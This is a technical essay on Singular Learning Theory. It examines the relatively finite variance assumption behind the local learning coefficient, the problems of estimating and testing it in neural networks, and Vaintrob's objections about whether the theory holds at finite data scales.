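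An appendix to *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes relatively finite variance as conceptually more significant than the other technical assumptions, and says it is "unclear how reasonable" the assumption is for experiments on real data. It adds that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that most can be relaxed case by case without losing the main conclusions. This is only partly reassuring for relatively finite variance, because in Watanabe's example with a single best distribution, the formula still gives an upper bound on the average free energy but is wrong as an expansion.

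The survey *Math for AI safety* states its "mild variance bound" after assuming that the model contains the true distribution. A page later it turns to trained networks, including a billion-parameter language model, for which that assumption can't be relied on. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions only "mild analytical conditions" and cites Chen and colleagues' paper on superposition for the details. That paper assumes relatively finite variance without checking it.

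Researchers have also applied the local learning coefficient and related methods to much larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports their use on Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on a reward model with 9 billion. It lists three gaps in this work: researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with, had no reference for how far the sampler may move the parameters, and did not separate the estimate from the Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters.

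### What an estimate needs

Much of this work does not need the condition, because the local learning coefficient λ(w*) is a volume exponent and only its link to the free energy depends on the variance. If the multiplicity is 1, then after halving an already small tolerance for excess loss, it takes about λ(w*) more bits to specify the parameters that meet it. Elliott and colleagues also separate the coefficient from this link in reinforcement learning, where they define the coefficient from the regret function and then prove a theorem connecting it to the posterior.

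An estimate of λ(w*) uses a finite dataset. The sampler draws parameters w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_N(w)) times a factor that keeps w close to w*, where L_N is the mean loss over the N available examples. The user chooses n, which need not equal N. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which estimates the coefficient for transformer language models, lists the sample size n as a hyperparameter, along with β and the strength of the pull towards w*.

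At a parameter where nβK(w) = 1, the noise in the exponent has a standard deviation of

nβ · √(Var(f)/N).

Suppose n and N are both a million and β = 1/log n. If the condition holds with C = 2, the noise is at most 0.38. In Watanabe's example, the noise is 5.2, which makes the estimate useless. Increasing N to a billion while keeping n at a million reduces the noise in his example to 0.17. An exact posterior average around the true optimum would then give 0.24, close to the correct volume exponent of 1/4.

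So a large enough dataset can make the estimate accurate even if the condition fails, but it doesn't restore the link to Bayesian inference. If we apply Bayes' rule to all billion points in this example, the average free energy contains a term of about −495, while (1/4) log n is 5.2. The estimate correctly describes the volume of good parameters, but that volume no longer determines the free energy.

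The practical estimator also relies on an unproved step. The theory confines the parameters to a ball, while the sampler uses a Gaussian term that pulls them towards w*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* conjectures that both give the same coefficient for suitable settings, and its experiments agree with this so far.

Comparisons between networks can be useful without any of these links. In that paper's experiments with ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all go with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The estimates cannot be calibrated because nobody knows the true coefficients of these networks, but the pattern is an empirical finding whether or not the variance condition holds. Explaining the higher accuracy by a lower λ requires the formula for the generalization loss, which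 assumes the condition, and a reason to apply a Bayesian formula to stochastic gradient descent.

### Evidence from curvature and gradient noise

Relatively finite variance requires the gradient's second moment I to vanish in every direction in which the Hessian J does, so measuring both matrices could provide indirect evidence about the condition. Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared matrices of this kind in small image classifiers and also used the Takeuchi criterion to estimate the gap between training and test loss. Murfet and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study in discussing measures based on the Hessian's spectrum, which they consider inappropriate for singular models. The directions in which J vanishes are the informative ones for the variance condition, but they are also the hardest to measure.

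To see which directions these are, consider a classifier that turns a list of scores into probabilities with a softmax. Its Hessian has two parts:

J = G + R.

G is the Fisher information computed from the network's own predicted probabilities. R contains the second derivatives of the scores, weighted by the errors in those probabilities, so it is zero if the predictions are exactly right. Let M be the largest ratio between the true probability of a class and the probability that the best network gives it. For every direction v,

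vᵀIv ≤ M · vᵀGv.

This holds because a small step along v changes the log probability of each class. Both sides average the squares of these changes, with the left side weighting them by the true probabilities and the right side by the predicted ones. With bounded scores, M is finite, so the left side is zero for any direction v with Gv = 0.

The test can therefore fail only if R cancels G. In that case the network's outputs change along v, and the average loss stays flat to second order only because the curvature of the network function compensates. The model of means on a circle shows the same cancellation in regression. When the truth is at a distance s from the centre, G and I are both 1, but J is s. Measuring the Fisher information alone would give 1 for every s, so it would not show that the test gets closer to failing as s approaches 0.

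Researchers usually compute the largest eigenvalues of these matrices, or traces that the largest eigenvalues dominate. Close agreement between I and J on these quantities gives no information about directions where J is almost zero. The Takeuchi criterion uses the trace of IJ⁻¹, which gives such directions a large weight. But in a large network J is not invertible in practice, so one has to discard small eigenvalues or add a small number to all of them. If one adds 0.01, a direction with I = 1 and J = 0 contributes 100 to the trace, and a direction with I = 1 and J = 0.0001 contributes 99. The condition fails in the first direction but can hold in the second, with a C of about 20,000.

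The choice of data causes another problem. In most of the ResNet18 runs, the training loss falls to zero, so the gradients on the training examples almost vanish, and so do I and J when computed from these examples. The gradients on new images are not small, but w* is generally not a minimum of the expected loss on new images, and the test applies only at a minimum.

### How to test the condition directly

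A direct test needs only the loss of each example under two sets of weights. For a network with weights w*, the log density ratio at a data point is

f = loss with weights w − loss with weights w*.

The test would go as follows:

1. Train the network, and set aside a large number of examples for the test.
2. Sample weights w near w* with the same sampler that researchers use to estimate λ(w*), at several temperatures, so that the excess loss covers several orders of magnitude.
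3. For each w, compute f on every held-out example, and then the mean of f and the mean of f².
4. Plot the ratio of the second number to the first as the mean of f goes to zero.

If the condition holds, the ratio stays bounded. Near the optimum it should be 2 if the model contains the true distribution, and it can be larger or smaller otherwise. If the condition fails as it does in Watanabe's example, the ratio grows like 1/√K.

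These outcomes can be hard to tell apart, as a variant of that example shows. If the squared distance from the truth to the model's centre is 1 + 0.001a² + a⁴ instead of 1 + a⁴, the optimum is regular, so the condition holds, with a ratio of 2,000 in the limit. The last column of the table gives the number of independent held-out examples needed to measure K to within 10 percent (one standard error) in the original example.

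| Excess loss K | Ratio in Watanabe's example | Ratio in the regular variant | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 150 thousand |
| 0.0001 | 142 | 137 | 140 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,415 | 1,000 | 140 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 14,142 | 1,962 | 140 trillion |

As K falls to 0.0001, the ratio rises at nearly the same rate in both cases. Telling them apart requires an excess loss of about one millionth and on the order of 100 billion examples. So many examples are needed because the mean of f is hard to estimate. Its relative error is √(ratio/(N·K)), which grows with the ratio being measured. The mean of f² is much easier to estimate because squares do not cancel.

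Text offers more data than images, but neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) are not independent, so the theory's data point is a whole passage and its f is a sum over tokens. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and any two terms in the sum have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the sum is about 11 times what it would be if the terms were independent. A test that treats tokens as separate data points would not detect this increase.

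The loss also has to be computed with higher precision than bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. When K is one millionth and the ratio is 2, a typical f is about 0.0014, but bfloat16 rounds losses near 3 to values 0.016 apart.

Training also stops short of an exact minimum of the average loss. In a regular model with d parameters that contains the truth, the best fit to n data points has an expected excess loss of about d/(2n), which is 0.0005 for a million parameters and a billion data points. At smaller scales, the loss around w* rises in some directions and falls in others. Where it rises, the mean of f is proportional to the step and the mean of f² to the step squared, so the ratio of the mean of f² to the mean of f goes to zero and the network seems to satisfy the condition. Where the loss falls, the mean of f is negative and the ratio is meaningless. Training on more data reduces the excess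 loss but does not eliminate it.

Random sampling also tends to hide a single direction with a large ratio. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, of which 999 have a ratio of 2 and one has a ratio of 1,000. Posterior samples vary in all of them at once, and each direction contributes equally to the excess loss on average, so the measured ratio is about 3. A better test is to adjust w to maximize the mean of f² at a fixed mean of f, then evaluate the result on fresh data. This search can find a large ratio but cannot rule out a larger one.

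The sampler stays close to w*, so near-ties between distant parameters need a separate check, such as comparing networks trained from different random starting points. Suppose two networks differ by 0.001 in average loss, and the difference on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio of variance to mean is 250, and the mean difference exceeds the noise only with more than 250,000 examples. This comparison takes little compute because it uses only ordinary test losses, and it could show whether near-ties are common in practice. It can't establish an exact tie, and neither network is likely to be the best one in its region.

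None of these measurements could prove or disprove the condition, because it concerns the limit as the excess loss approaches zero. The ratio might start to rise, or stop rising, at excess losses too small to measure.

### Does it matter at finite data?

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a more basic doubt in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory's predictions hold for a fixed network and data distribution once n is large enough, but objects that n may have to be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. If a network can only approximate the function that would make its loss singular, its true loss at infinite data differs slightly from that singular loss, and a small difference is enough to make the minimum regular. Only symmetries of the architecture remain, and in his view their effect is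 small compared with the singular-looking behaviour that researchers measure.

The best tanh network for an unrealizable truth has no spare hidden units, which supports part of this argument. The remaining exact symmetries can be minor. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For a unit with 1,000 inputs and one output, this symmetry removes one effective parameter out of 1,002. It also leaves f at zero, so it cannot violate the variance condition.

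In Lakkapragada's experiments, a regular model shows behaviour that looks singular. He fits polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points from a polynomial of the same degree. The model is regular because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. It also contains the truth, so λ is half the number of coefficients. His estimates of λ are below this value, and further below it on shorter intervals. He attributes this to singularities created by restricting the inputs, but the model has none on any of these intervals.

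The estimates are low because high powers of x hardly affect the loss. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001. With 500 uniformly distributed inputs, the usual β and Lakkapragada's setting for the pull towards w*, an exact posterior average would give an estimate below 2 for every degree, although the true λ is 5.5 for degree 10 and 500.5 for degree 1,000. Even for degree 10, the estimate would need more than ten trillion data points to approach 5.5. The variance condition holds in all these cases, so satisfying it does not answer Vaintrob's objection.

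Vaintrob's own examples are a network that learns modular addition and the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. For modular addition, he relies on a mean-field analysis, which treats each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution. In this analysis, the free energy is, to first order, a fixed amount per neuron. That amount is a numerical integral and is generally irrational, whereas learning coefficients are always rational. In the matrix example, the singular values of trained weight matrices fall off roughly as a power law, with an exponent of 0.3 to 0.5. A singular model has to treat the small singular values as zero and the large ones as clearly separated from zero, but there is no gap between the two groups. Vaintrob reports that even the power of n in the resulting free energy prediction is wrong, though he leaves out much of the mathematics.

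A simpler model that also lacks a gap makes this plausible. Suppose a regular model has a million parameters and the curvature in direction i is 1/i². The estimator effectively counts the directions whose curvature is large enough to matter at the chosen scale. With a pull of strength 1, it gives about 78 when nβ is 10,000 and about 785 when nβ is a million. The true λ is 500,000, and the estimate gets close to it only when nβ is well above 10¹². At every practical scale, the estimate grows as a power of n, although it should be constant.

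The usual reply is that asymptotic formulas often work long before any theorem guarantees it, so their range of validity has to be tested by experiment. Deep linear networks provide stronger evidence than the toy model of superposition, where the agreement depended partly on terms that the formula left out. Their estimated coefficients match the theoretical ones in models with up to 100 million parameters. Lakkapragada obtains a similar result for products of two low-rank matrices, with a fitted curve about 12 percent below the theoretical one. In these tests, however, the model contains the true distribution and the flat directions are exactly flat. Vaintrob's matrix example uses the same kind of network without that advantage.

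Lakkapragada also tried to use the difference in free energy between two phases of training to predict how long a network takes to pass from one to the next. In 168 networks that learned modular addition, the relationship had the expected sign but explained little of the variation. In the toy model of superposition, the sign depended on how he detected the transitions.

Vaintrob does not dispute the value of the measurements, but proposes describing them in terms from physics, such as heat capacity, which apply at any scale and do not presuppose a singularity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* also mentions the heat capacity interpretation and describes the "learning capacity" of Chen, Chang and Chaudhari as a finite-n version of the coefficient.

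The variance condition also has a counterpart at finite n. Suppose an estimate at the scale of the actual dataset gives λ = 100. The posterior then typically reaches an excess loss of about 100/n. At that loss, the log density ratio summed over the dataset has a mean of 100. If the ratio of E[f²] to E[f] at that scale is 2, the sum has a standard deviation of 14, and the mean exceeds the noise. If the ratio is 1,000, the standard deviation is 316, and the noise exceeds the mean. Given enough held-out data, the direct test could measure this ratio for a real network, because it does not require the limit.
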